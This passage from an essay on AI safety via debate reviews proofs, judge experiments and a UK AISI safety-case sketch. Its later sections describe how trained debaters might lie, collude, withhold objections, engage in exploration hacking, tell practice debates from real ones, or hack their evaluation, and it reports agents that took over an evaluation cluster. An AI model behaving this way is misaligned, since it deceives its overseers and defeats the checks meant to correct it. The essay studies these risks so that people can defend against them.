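The doubly-efficient debate theorems show that a few human answers can settle what the program would have concluded if people had answered all its questions. The prover-estimator theorem shows that, under its conditions, Alice gets the highest payoff by giving the answer that the human's judgements support. In both cases, whether that answer is right depends on the program and the people.

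The model of random answers covers ordinary disagreement but not shared mistakes. If 70% of people wrongly see a flaw in a good study, Alice's honest answer is 70%, and Bob has no reason to object. Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed such mistakes as an open problem in 2023. The later proposal to let Bob overrule a small fraction of the human's answers is one attempt to address them.

The debaters also have to predict people very accurately. In the published proof for random answers, with K = 1, an honest Alice must predict the share of people who would say yes to within 1/1,200. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may expect too much of AI systems, and ask whether rougher predictions would be enough.

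Finally, an oracle's answer to a question, or its probability of giving that answer, doesn't depend on what anyone asked before. But whether the housing officer thought the council's promise was binding depended on whether he had already heard about the emergency room. A protocol can avoid this by asking him each question on its own, with no memory of the debate. He would then answer consistently, but whoever wrote the question would have decided whether it mentioned the emergency room.

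## Does debate make real judges more accurate?

Proofs about debate take the judge's answers to small questions as given, so only experiments can show whether real judges pick the right side after reading a debate. Researchers have run such experiments on people and AI models since 2022. Debate has usually helped when the debaters could read something the judge couldn't. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate helped some judges, made no difference to others and made a few less accurate.

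### Hiding the text from the judge

To score a judge, experimenters need questions that they can answer and the judge can't. They usually get them by hiding a text from the judge. Many trials use QuALITY, a reading test with passages of several thousand words and difficult multiple-choice questions. Two debaters read the passage, then one argues for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. The judge can't read the passage, but sees the question, the two answers and the debate, which may include quotes from the passage.

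The experimenters can compare the judge's accuracy after the debate with accuracy in three other conditions:

- With no help, the judge sees only the question and the answers.
- In consultancy, a single adviser who has read the passage argues for one answer, which may be wrong.
- With full access, the judge reads the passage.

The verdict of a judge who has read the whole passage stands in for the idealized verdict, because that judge has all the relevant facts. In the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, the equivalent was seeing all the pixels.

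A judge who has read the passage is only a rough stand-in for the idealized judge. Reading the passage supplies missing facts but doesn't correct a reader's biases, and few readers have strong prejudices about the plot of a short story. The debaters also don't need to be smarter than the judge, who could do as well as they do with the passage, whereas debate is meant for questions the judge couldn't answer even with every relevant document.

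### An adviser without an opponent

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) established consultancy as the main alternative to debate. The experimenters assign a consultant an answer to argue for, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can ask the consultant questions. This imitates ordinary training from human feedback, in which a person rates an AI's answer and nobody points out its faults.

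A very trusting judge makes consultancy easy to beat. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, the speaker said the AI judge in one earlier experiment believed the consultant about 90% of the time. If that holds whichever answer the consultant defends, the judge is right 90% of the time when the consultant is right and 10% of the time when the consultant is wrong. The average is 50%, the same as guessing, so debate can beat that score without being very useful.

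*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) adds two tougher versions of consultancy. Ensembled consultancy averages the results of two separate consultancies, one for each answer. In double consultancy, the judge reads the speeches for both answers together, but neither consultant sees what the other wrote. The judge can therefore compare the two cases, and any further advantage of debate has to come from the debaters answering each other.

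Another objection is that assigning answers makes the consultant artificially bad. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, prefer open consultancy, in which the AI defends the answer it chose itself. Suppose an AI gets 80% of questions right. A judge who believes everything it says scores 80% in open consultancy, but only 50% when experimenters assign it the right answer half the time. An oversight method has to work both for an AI that is doing its best, which open consultancy represents better, and for one that may be trying to mislead, which assigned consultancy represents better.

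Comparing debate with no help is simpler, since a judge who does better alone has no use for the debate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) choose the baseline according to the debaters' advantage over the judge. They compare debate with consultancy when the debaters have read a text that the judge can't see, and with the judge answering alone when the debaters' only advantage is that they are stronger models.

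### What debate adds when the judge can't read the passage

In the first trials, Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) had people debate QuALITY questions in one or two turns each. The debates did not significantly improve human judges' accuracy.

A year later, Michael and colleagues found that longer debates between skilled human debaters clearly improved judges' accuracy. The human judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Several things had changed since the earlier trials, so the improvement over them may have come from the longer exchange, the better debaters or the judges' more active role. Debates between copies of GPT-4 did not help in the same way, which suggests that the debaters' skill mattered.

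Michael and colleagues also examined the judges' mistakes. Judges often ended a debate too early, sometimes right after changing their minds, and some missed a clear argument from the honest side. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater could have used the evidence in the story better. Optimal play by the honest debaters might therefore have raised judges' accuracy. But the dishonest debaters weren't playing optimally either, and better lies would have lowered it.

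Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models and still found large gains on hidden texts. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% with no help. AI judges' accuracy rose from 48% to 76%. They also made the debaters more persuasive by generating several arguments at each turn and keeping the one most likely to win. Judges became more accurate when both debaters were more persuasive. In consultancy, judges became less accurate as the adviser became more persuasive, since nobody contradicts an adviser who has the wrong answer.

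If the argument for debate is right, we should expect these results when the judge lacks facts. A long passage contains a few sentences that settle the question, and the two debaters find them for the judge. The advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too. Elasky and colleagues infer that some of the gain comes from finding evidence rather than from checking arguments. A good search tool might provide part of that gain without any debate.

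### When the judge can see the whole problem

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate on mathematics, coding, logic and image interpretation as well as on hidden texts. In the added tasks, weak AI judges could see the whole problem but were worse at solving it than the debaters. Judges were still more accurate with debate than with assigned consultancy. But debate offered little improvement over letting the judge answer alone, and accuracy could fall when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

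A judge who is already accurate has more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to correct. Suppose debates persuade judges to abandon 10% of their right answers and 40% of their wrong ones. A judge who starts at 50% accuracy loses 5 points and gains 20, ending at 65%. A judge who starts at 85% loses 8.5 points and gains only 6, ending at 82.5%. Researchers who tested only the second judge would conclude that debate does harm, even though the debates correct errors at four times the rate at which they create them.

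Many AI judges are highly accurate before a debate begins because they learned the relevant facts in training. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues asked models to choose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development. The models then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words.

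| AI judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain in accuracy and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Gemma, a small open model, was fairly accurate before the debate but no better than chance after it.

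Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the judge is somewhat weaker than the debaters. Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters in ability to learn much from them, and Gemma too weak to evaluate their arguments. They call this tentative because they compared ready-made models instead of varying only the gap in ability. Kenton and colleagues explained poor results differently, saying that developers train models to answer questions directly, so judging a debate is unfamiliar to them.

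Elasky and colleagues looked for something they could measure in advance. They used programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles, because a computer can check the answers. One model, the proposer, gave a solution and defended it. A critic, played by the same model, said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. The baseline was open consultancy, in which the proposer also defended its own solution.

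| Task | Debaters and judge | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 74%, 65% | 14.0 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | none |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 68%, 59% | 1.4 points, not significant |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | 14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 61%, 29% | 15.7 points |

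The gains are in macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to recognizing right solutions and recognizing wrong ones. A judge who approves everything gets a low score even if most solutions are right. The first pair's gain halved to 7.3 points with simpler prompts, so the wording of the prompts matters a good deal.

In the three pairs that improved, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken, treating the criticism as testimony to summarize. The difference in problem-solving ability doesn't explain which pairs improved, because the two Qwen pairs had similar gaps and only one improved.

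For the pairs that improved, the critic mainly stopped the judge from approving wrong solutions. The share approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while judges rejected right solutions about as often as before. If the verdicts serve as training rewards, this is more useful than rejecting fewer right solutions, because approving a wrong solution teaches the model to produce more like it.

Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Their format also differs from the debate game because the critic may agree with the proposer and both can win, so the judge gets something more like a second opinion than a contest. The two conditions they found are still worth checking before anyone relies on a debate, because a developer can test both on problems with known answers.

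In their trials, the critic's opening statement provided almost all of the benefit with less compute, and further rounds of argument added nothing. This fits poorly with a theory in which the debaters narrow a dispute turn by turn, though these debaters did not try to do this. The value of further rounds may also depend on the judge's ability. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind, found no benefit from a rebuttal with the standard judge. The rebuttal did help when the researchers switched off the judge's private reasoning and limited its response to fewer than fifty words. A judge that can work out the mathematics alone can check a criticism without hearing the reply.

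### Judges who already have an opinion

Most people have views about vaccines, but not about a story they haven't read. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited judges with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 and asked them to assess factual claims about the disease, drawn from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific papers. Debate between two AIs raised the judges' accuracy by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%.

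In these trials, human judges were right 70.1% of the time. Rahman and colleagues also tested AI judges with human-like personas, which were right 78.5% of the time. Part of the AI judges' lead may come from information about the pandemic in their training data.

Carro and colleagues ran a larger test of the same idea with 507 people in five conditions. They chose subjects that few people know much about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the participants started with a false general belief. For example, someone who thought supersonic aircraft had never existed would probably also believe that American policy in the 1970s only supported exploratory research, when in fact it restricted an existing market. Each participant saw only one debate, so earlier debates could not affect their judgment.

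| Condition | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, same question afterwards | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, related question afterwards | 50.6% | 58.4% |

The second row is the main result, and the gain is statistically significant. Consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate.

The experiment is stronger evidence that people improved after reading debates than that debate is better than consultancy. The debate group started ten points lower than the consultancy group, and below chance, so it had more room to improve. The final scores differ by about nine points, but with roughly a hundred people in each condition, the margin of error on that difference is about 14 points either way.

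The third row shows whether people had revised their general belief or only their answer to one question. Someone who learns from the debate that there was a market for supersonic flight should also correctly answer a question about a later accident. Carro and colleagues take the result as a sign that the correction carries over to related questions, but the accuracy of 58.4% was not significantly better than guessing.

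Judges were still wrong about 42% of the time after a debate. Their more confident verdicts were somewhat more reliable. Among people who judged debates alone or before a group discussion, 61% of all verdicts were right, compared with 74% of verdicts given with at least 75% confidence. A trainer could discard the less confident verdicts, but about a quarter of the rest would still be wrong.

In its research agenda, UK AISI had suggested weighting judges' votes by confidence and letting judges discuss the question. Carro and colleagues tried both. After the debate, a simple majority vote was right 62.5% of the time and a confidence-weighted vote 65.3% of the time, a difference too small to favour either. Groups that talked for three to ten minutes after the debate did no better than their members had done before talking.

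Carro and colleagues also instructed AI judges to hold a true or a false belief about the subject. Among Claude Sonnet 4 judges, debate raised accuracy from 91% to 93% for those with the true belief and lowered it from 13% to 8% for those with the false one. The second group looks like the biased judge whom debate makes worse. Other models responded differently; for example, the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro judges with the false belief rose from 4% to 20%. But Carro and colleagues told the models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to abandon it for good reasons, so the results may show how each model resolved that conflict more than how it revises its beliefs.

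Discussion among AI judges sometimes favoured the wrong side. In panels of three Sonnet 4 judges, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time, even though the judges who were right had been more confident. Requiring the panel to agree lowered its accuracy from 49% to 44%. In panels that mixed different models and personas, a lone judge who was wrong gave way more often than one who was right, and discussion made panels of seven more accurate. Larger panels brought no reliable improvement.

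The debaters in these trials didn't know what the judge believed. Carro and colleagues recorded the judges' opinions but withheld them from the debaters, so an honest debater couldn't address a judge's particular mistake. A misunderstanding went uncorrected for the same reason in the informal OpenAI debate that the honest expert lost. Debaters who knew the judge's beliefs might correct more errors, though a dishonest debater could use the same knowledge to mislead the judge.

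### Stronger debaters

Debate is supposed to keep working as AI systems become more capable than their judges. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* by matching many models of different strengths in four games between an overseer and a system trying to get past it. The games were debate, a version of the party game Mafia, a search for hidden backdoors in computer code, and a war game.

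More capable judges did better in debate, while stronger debaters hardly changed the result. Engels and colleagues find this promising because it suggests that a good judge can withstand very persuasive debaters. Khan and colleagues, however, had found that stronger debaters made the judge more accurate. The difference may arise because debaters in their experiments could quote from a text hidden from the judge, and a better debater can find better evidence in it.

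At a given gap in ability, overseers succeeded more often in debate than in the other three games, though in every game they did worse as the gap widened. The comparison makes debate look somewhat better than it is, because a judge choosing between two sides can be right half the time by guessing, an advantage that someone looking for a backdoor in a program doesn't have.

Most of these debaters were ordinary models asked to debate, whereas the theory is about debaters trained to win. Arnesen and colleagues trained a model by having it debate itself over QuALITY passages. The judge, another model, became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. Training consultants to persuade the judge brought no such improvement, even with the tougher baselines and a judge less trusting than earlier ones.

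In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment tried a substitute for training that takes less compute. For each problem, the group generated 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 replies to each criticism. To imitate a more strongly trained debater, it picked the judge's favorite from a larger number of these samples. The group measured how often the chosen solution was correct, rather than how often the judge was, because users will eventually get the solution.

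On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's approval alone raised their approval but lowered their accuracy, because it favored answers that looked right to a weak judge. With a critic added, more selection produced more correct solutions, but selecting the strongest criticisms did no better than using ordinary ones. Allowing a reply to the critic helped on programming problems and visual puzzles but hurt on formal mathematical proofs.

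The experiment covered only 28 questions, so it could easily have missed a small benefit from better critics. The debaters also couldn't reason privately before writing, so a critic would sometimes announce a flaw, realize it wasn't one, and move on to the next. By the time it found a real flaw, the judge no longer believed it.

Full training can produce tactics that don't appear in a few dozen samples. In the DeepMind trials, a model was trained through debate to solve mathematical problems while a weaker model judged. The judge remained about as good at recognizing correct answers as it had been at the start, whereas it became steadily worse during training when it rated solutions without a critic. But this success depended on limiting each criticism to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won nearly every debate, because the judge was biased towards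 length. The limit also prevents an honest critic from fully explaining a subtle mistake.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train prover-estimator debate on claims about QuALITY passages. The training failed, producing strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed nothing useful. Guan and Hou conclude that ordinary training may not reach an honest equilibrium even when the incentives at equilibrium favor honesty. However, their model had only about a billion parameters and may have been too weak to split up an argument sensibly. A stronger model checked the final subclaims, so the trial also provides little evidence about weak judges.

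### Questions without an answer key

No trial has tested debate in the situation it is meant for, where debaters far more capable than the judge play close to optimally on a question whose answer nobody knows. The 2018 digit experiment had nearly optimal play, but the debaters could only reveal pixels. The later trials have real arguments, but the debaters miss strong arguments they could have made and argue for only a few turns. Elasky and colleagues used puzzles with a large gap between debaters and judge, but the researchers could look up the solutions.

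An average score is also weak evidence of how a judge would perform against an optimal debater, who would seek out the judge's rare mistakes. The debaters in Carro and colleagues' trials had little chance to do this because they had to defend fixed statements.

Judges can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) points out that most studies check whether the judge rejected a bad solution, but not whether the judge found what was wrong with it. A critic might claim that a program fails on an empty list when it really fails on negative numbers. A judge who believes the critic and rejects the program is still scored as correct. On harder problems, where neither the critic nor the judge can find the real mistake, the same habits of making and believing false criticisms could lead judges to reject good programs.

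Recchia and colleagues collected solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding, law and the constructed language Lojban, with experts' notes on where each one goes wrong. If debate stopped working on harder questions, researchers could use these notes to distinguish between two explanations. Judges might be making more random mistakes, or debaters on both sides might have turned to misleading arguments because the truth no longer gave them much advantage. The second would be worse, because training would then reward dishonesty.

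Experts can't write such notes for questions they can't answer. Anthropic described one way around this in a progress update from autumn 2023. The judge would be trained extensively on debates about questions with known answers, and the judge and debaters would learn together which rules of argument lead to accurate verdicts. It is hard to test whether those rules would also lead to accurate verdicts on questions nobody can answer.

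Questions of value may have no correct answer to check a judge against. An earlier experiment by Carro's group, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), used subjective questions, so the researchers couldn't calculate the judges' accuracy, but they could measure what persuaded them. The AI debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the side they already favoured, and when they spoke in turn, the judge tended to favour whoever spoke second. The preference for the second speaker is a fault, because the order of speaking has nothing to do with the question. The advantage of arguing from belief is harder to interpret. It would help judges reach the right answer on factual questions if the debaters' beliefs were usually right, but on subjective questions it may just pass the model's opinions on to the judge.

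## Would AIs trained to win debates argue honestly?

Even if honesty is the best strategy in a debate, developers have to train systems that find it. Training adjusts a network a little at a time towards whatever wins, and it may stop short of optimal play or never settle on a strategy. It may also produce a debater that is honest only because honesty wins, and such a debater might not stay honest once it has something else to gain.

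### Almost optimal play

No practical system will play debate perfectly, so it matters how nearly perfect debaters behave. Irving and colleagues hope that such debaters would still try to be honest, sometimes missing an argument but never misleading the judge on purpose. They admit this hope is "far from a solid argument".

Suppose Alice and Bob are equally good, honest debaters who each win half their debates. Alice then starts lying on one question in a thousand, and Bob always catches her. Her win rate falls from 50% to 49.95%, a difference that training could easily miss. She is still playing almost optimally. But if the user later takes her opening answers without a debate, and the question she lies about is whether a new drug is safe, the lie could do a lot of harm.

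A judge who cares mostly about which side has the better argument, and less about flaws, may forgive a small lie in a good case, so Alice risks even less by lying.

A losing debater also has a reason to gamble. In Go, a player who is behind may start a large fight, which lowers their expected score but raises their chance of winning. A debater might gamble by searching for a subtle argument that nobody has considered, which would be useful, or by lying. Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge could give Alice a score between −1 and 1, and Bob the opposite score. Suppose Alice is behind, with a 20% chance of winning if she is honest and a 30% chance if she lies. If only wins count, she lies. But if honesty would score −0.2 on average, while the lie would score 0.2 if it worked and −1 if Bob exposed it, lying would average −0.64, so she stays honest. However, the judge would have to decide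 how well each side did, which is harder than naming a winner.

Bob also has to be strong enough to catch the lie. Using the same network for both debaters gives them equal ability, but the speaking order may still favor one of them. They could speak simultaneously, though this may make the game harder to learn. The judge could also read two debates with the speaking order reversed and decide who did better overall, but this doubles the judge's reading. In Go, the second player gets 6.5 extra points, and debate could use a similar handicap if judges gave scores.

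### Forgetting how to catch a liar

In self-play, a system practises against itself, so its opponent is always of about the right difficulty. Both debaters start out playing more or less at random, so at first Alice only has to beat a random opponent. As she improves, Bob has to improve too. Self-play had worked very well in Go, chess, shogi and the video game Dota 2, but Irving and colleagues knew of no theory explaining why it should converge to optimal play.

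In some games, simple learning methods don't settle on a strategy. If two people play rock-paper-scissors and each keeps switching to whatever beats the other's last choice, they cycle through the three options forever and never reach the optimal strategy, which is to choose at random with each option equally likely.

Irving and colleagues describe how debate training could also cycle between honesty and lying. Both debaters learn to be honest and to expose lies. Once neither of them lies, they get no practice at exposing lies and may forget how. One of them then goes back to lying and wins for a while. If the developers stop training at that point, they end up with a dishonest debater.

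One remedy is to save copies of the debaters throughout training and use them as later opponents, so that the debaters keep facing dishonest opponents. The first version of AlphaGo trained against a pool of earlier versions of itself, while later versions did not. Irving and colleagues warn that the method isn't guaranteed to work. An old copy also uses only the lies it had learned when it was saved, so it gives no practice against new ones.

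In the experiments described earlier, self-play worked well on reading passages, but Guan and Hou's attempt to train prover-estimator debate failed.

Arguing well may also take more capacity than knowing the right answer. Systems trained through debate would then be weaker than others of the same size, and developers might choose not to use debate. Irving and colleagues reply that training a system to answer directly often requires a second network anyway. They also think looking for objections to your own view is a good way to reason, so a strong system might do it without debate training. If debate does delay strong systems, they expect people to get most of the benefit by waiting, as long as the delay is acceptable.

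### Why not reward both debaters for honesty?

Training an AI to be as convincing as possible sounds like training it to deceive. Irving and colleagues share this concern, but point out that other systems trained on rewards can also learn to fool whatever gives the reward. Debate at least gives an opponent a reason to expose the deception.

Rewarding both debaters for honesty wouldn't help, because the reward could depend only on whether they seem honest to the judge. Suppose each debater gets 1 point if both seem honest, but if one exposes the other's lie, the liar gets 0 and the other gets 1. Alice tells a lie that the judge is inclined to believe. Bob gets 1 point if he exposes her, but he also gets 1 if he backs her up with a consistent lie, so he has no reason to expose her.

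In a zero-sum debate, a debater who backs up an opponent's lie has an even chance of winning, worth half a point on average, while one who exposes the lie earns a full point. Irving and colleagues keep the game zero-sum for this reason.

The debaters can't gain by trading favours over several debates either. If Alice lets Bob's lie pass today and he lets hers pass tomorrow, each debate still has only one winner, so no bargain can leave both of them with more wins. Letting debaters remember earlier debates therefore doesn't change optimal play.

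This protection depends on the debaters having no goal except winning. If they also have goals outside the debate, they may have something to trade.

Irving and colleagues also consider letting each debater see the other's thoughts, meaning the network's internal activity during earlier turns. If Alice lied deliberately, Bob could easily find out, though he would still have to convince the judge. The training algorithm would have to treat these thoughts as fixed, or it might teach Alice to have thoughts that make Bob play badly. Seeing her thoughts wouldn't help much against an obfuscated argument, because Alice doesn't know where the mistake is either.

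Another variation uses a different debater for every statement, so later debaters have no stake in defending an earlier debater's lie. But the judge has to evaluate each statement separately, which may be much harder than picking an overall winner.

### The safety case as a chain

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In its 2025 sketch, UK AISI asks what would have to be true, besides the theory of debate, for developers to make such a case. The example is an AI company that uses a system internally for AI research, on tasks that would take a person 5 to 15 days. One copy of the system answers developers' questions and can't run code. Another works for, say, 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper, after which the datacentre is reset.

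UK AISI argues that debate should reward correct answers when combined with evidence that the AI explored enough strategies, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and good human input. Researchers call this outer alignment. Inner alignment means that the trained system pursues what the training signal rewards. UK AISI doesn't claim to prove inner alignment. It proposes to keep training the system during use, in a setting where a few mistakes would do little damage.

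The safety case then rests on four claims, where ε is some small error rate:

| Claim | Main support | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium | Further training gains little, and the answers look reasonable | Evidence that the AI explored enough |
| Near such an equilibrium, the AI is wrong in at most a fraction ε of cases | Theory of prover-estimator debate | Assurance that arguments are stable and human answers good enough |
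| The error rate doesn't rise above ε during use | Continued training through debate | Evidence that the AI still isn't holding back |
| Errors at this rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome | An isolated datacentre and regular resets | Assurance that the isolation works and no single error is catastrophic |

UK AISI doesn't think anyone can yet make a strong case for safety this way. It suggests adding independent evidence, such as studies of the model's internal workings and tests that give the AI a chance to misbehave. It leaves out questions that involve value judgements, so the case wouldn't cover the housing officer's decision.

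### Strategies that the AI never tries

Training can reinforce only what the AI tries. Suppose Bob doesn't want people to learn about a certain counterargument, so he avoids using it even when it would win. If he uses it once in a million debates, it has only about a 1% chance of coming up in 10,000 training debates. UK AISI calls this exploration hacking.

Collusion could persist even in a zero-sum game. Bob would win more often by exposing Alice's lies, but if he never tries, training has no success to reinforce. The debaters could then get stuck at a local equilibrium, where no small change in strategy helps either of them, even though a larger change would.

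UK AISI has some early ideas for detecting this. Developers could train Bob further while keeping Alice fixed. If her reward barely falls, this is evidence that she wasn't avoiding better strategies. The test works only if Bob really tries to beat her, which is uncertain if he is a copy of the same AI. Developers could also sample many attempts from a weaker model that they trust and see how much the best ones improve on the rest. This would give a rough minimum for what the stronger model ought to discover in training. UK AISI also expects to need new methods for looking inside the network.

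It considers this problem easier to define than finding hidden motives. Developers have to show that the AI isn't giving up much reward, whatever its reasons. But the reward has to be right, because if judges are easy to fool, an AI that explores more will find more ways to fool them.

Even without exploration hacking, training might not find a good equilibrium. If a game is small enough for its strategies to fit in a table, a computer can find the equilibrium in time proportional to the table's size. Language models don't fit in a table, and UK AISI calls this result weak evidence. Turning knowledge a model has picked up through shortcuts into step-by-step arguments might take far too long. Training might also get stuck, or a very capable AI might manipulate how training changes it. UK AISI assumes the system isn't capable enough to manipulate its training, and says its view that exploration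 hacking is the main obstacle is "mostly a hunch".

### When a few mistakes are affordable

While the system is in use, the models still debate its answers and actions, and developers retrain the models at regular intervals. UK AISI borrows Christiano's definition of a low-stakes setting, in which a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage. For example, if a bad decision wastes at most £1,000 of computing time and developers retrain the system after every 500 decisions, bad decisions can waste at most £500,000 between updates. A large company could afford that, but it might not recover from even one bad decision that let the AI copy itself to outside computers.

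The average error rate doesn't show how the errors are spread out. Suppose a system takes 1,000 actions in each 12-hour run, and 1% of its actions are bad. It might take about ten bad actions in every run, or none in 99 runs and only bad ones in the hundredth. Resetting the datacentre makes it harder for the system to coordinate its actions across runs, but it can still coordinate them within a run.

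Developers apply an extra check to the research paper that leaves the datacentre. They train a version of the model to assess the paper, hold several debates about it, and use it only if it passes every debate. If a bad paper has an independent 20% chance of passing each debate, it has about a 0.03% chance of passing all five debates, but repetition doesn't help against systematic errors.

None of this stops honest debaters from disclosing information that should stay private, the problem that Chiesa and colleagues studied.

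### What does a winning debater want?

An AI may argue honestly in a debate because it values honesty, because it wants to win, or because it has some other aim and doesn't want its developers to change it. A correct verdict rewards the honest argument in all three cases. Similarly, a manager sees the same careful work from a new employee on probation whether the employee cares about the work or is waiting for access to the company's accounts.

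Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, including Yudkowsky (2025), argue in *The Problem* that AI far more capable than people is very likely to pursue goals, and that these are very likely to be the wrong ones. If they are right, a better judge isn't enough. Debate might ensure that the AI is rewarded for correct answers, but an AI with the wrong goals would also have a reason to give them as long as wrong answers would get it retrained.

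In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano, a co-author of the original debate paper, argues that current training methods produce AI models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and even manipulate people to get them. When developers penalize cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

An AI that wants only a high score is much like the debater in the theory. If the judge is good enough and honesty is the only way to win, it will be honest. But it might also look for ways to win without debating. In the Hugging Face hack, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the cluster that ran their evaluation. Irving and colleagues had earlier raised a similar worry, that the debater Alice might hack the debate software. According to Christiano, the hack differed from an attempted AI takeover mainly in that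 the agents didn't see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over fully.

An AI with aims besides winning is harder to deal with, because a zero-sum reward doesn't make those aims zero-sum. Suppose Alice and Bob are copies of the same network, and both want systems like themselves to have access to more computers. They debate whether it is safe to grant that access. Only one of them can win the debate, but both get what they want if the judge says yes. Bob, who is arguing against access, may therefore withhold an objection that would have won him the debate.

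In training, Bob loses the debate if he keeps quiet. If he sometimes speaks up, the learning algorithm will reinforce that, and he should gradually stop holding back. But this only works if he tries speaking up often enough, and developers would need exploration guarantees to ensure that he does. Bob may also be able to tell practice debates from real ones. He could then argue honestly in practice and still hold back in the debate that decides whether he gets the computers.

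UK AISI answers that the real debates are part of training too. If Bob holds back in one, the next update can correct him, provided someone finds out and the damage is still small. This is a good answer for ordinary research tasks, but much less reassuring if an irreversible decision depends on the first real debate. UK AISI limits its main argument to low-stakes settings and systems that aren't extremely superhuman, though it has ideas for extending the argument to high-stakes settings. Developers could use a system within these limits for alignment research before they have to trust a more capable one.

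Yudkowsky and Irving discussed their disagreements for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records that they began by taking turns stating beliefs the other might reject, raising or lowering a hand to show how much they disagreed. Yudkowsky said he expected superalignment, the problem of aligning AI far more capable than people, to be "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving, now chief scientist at a new organization called Resolution, indicated strong disagreement.

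The safety case gives some support to each view. Even with better theorems, a company would have to keep the datacentre isolated, pay for continued training after the system seemed to work, and refuse to let it make irreversible decisions. Companies under commercial pressure may well fail to do one of these things, which supports Yudkowsky's pessimism about institutions. But researchers can work on the missing pieces separately, and have made progress on some. Obfuscated arguments looked like a serious limit on debate in 2020, and prover-estimator debate now offers a solution for stable arguments. Gradual progress is useful as long as developers can learn from a system's mistakes, but an AI whose first serious mistake could be irreversible would need a complete safety case before anyone used it.
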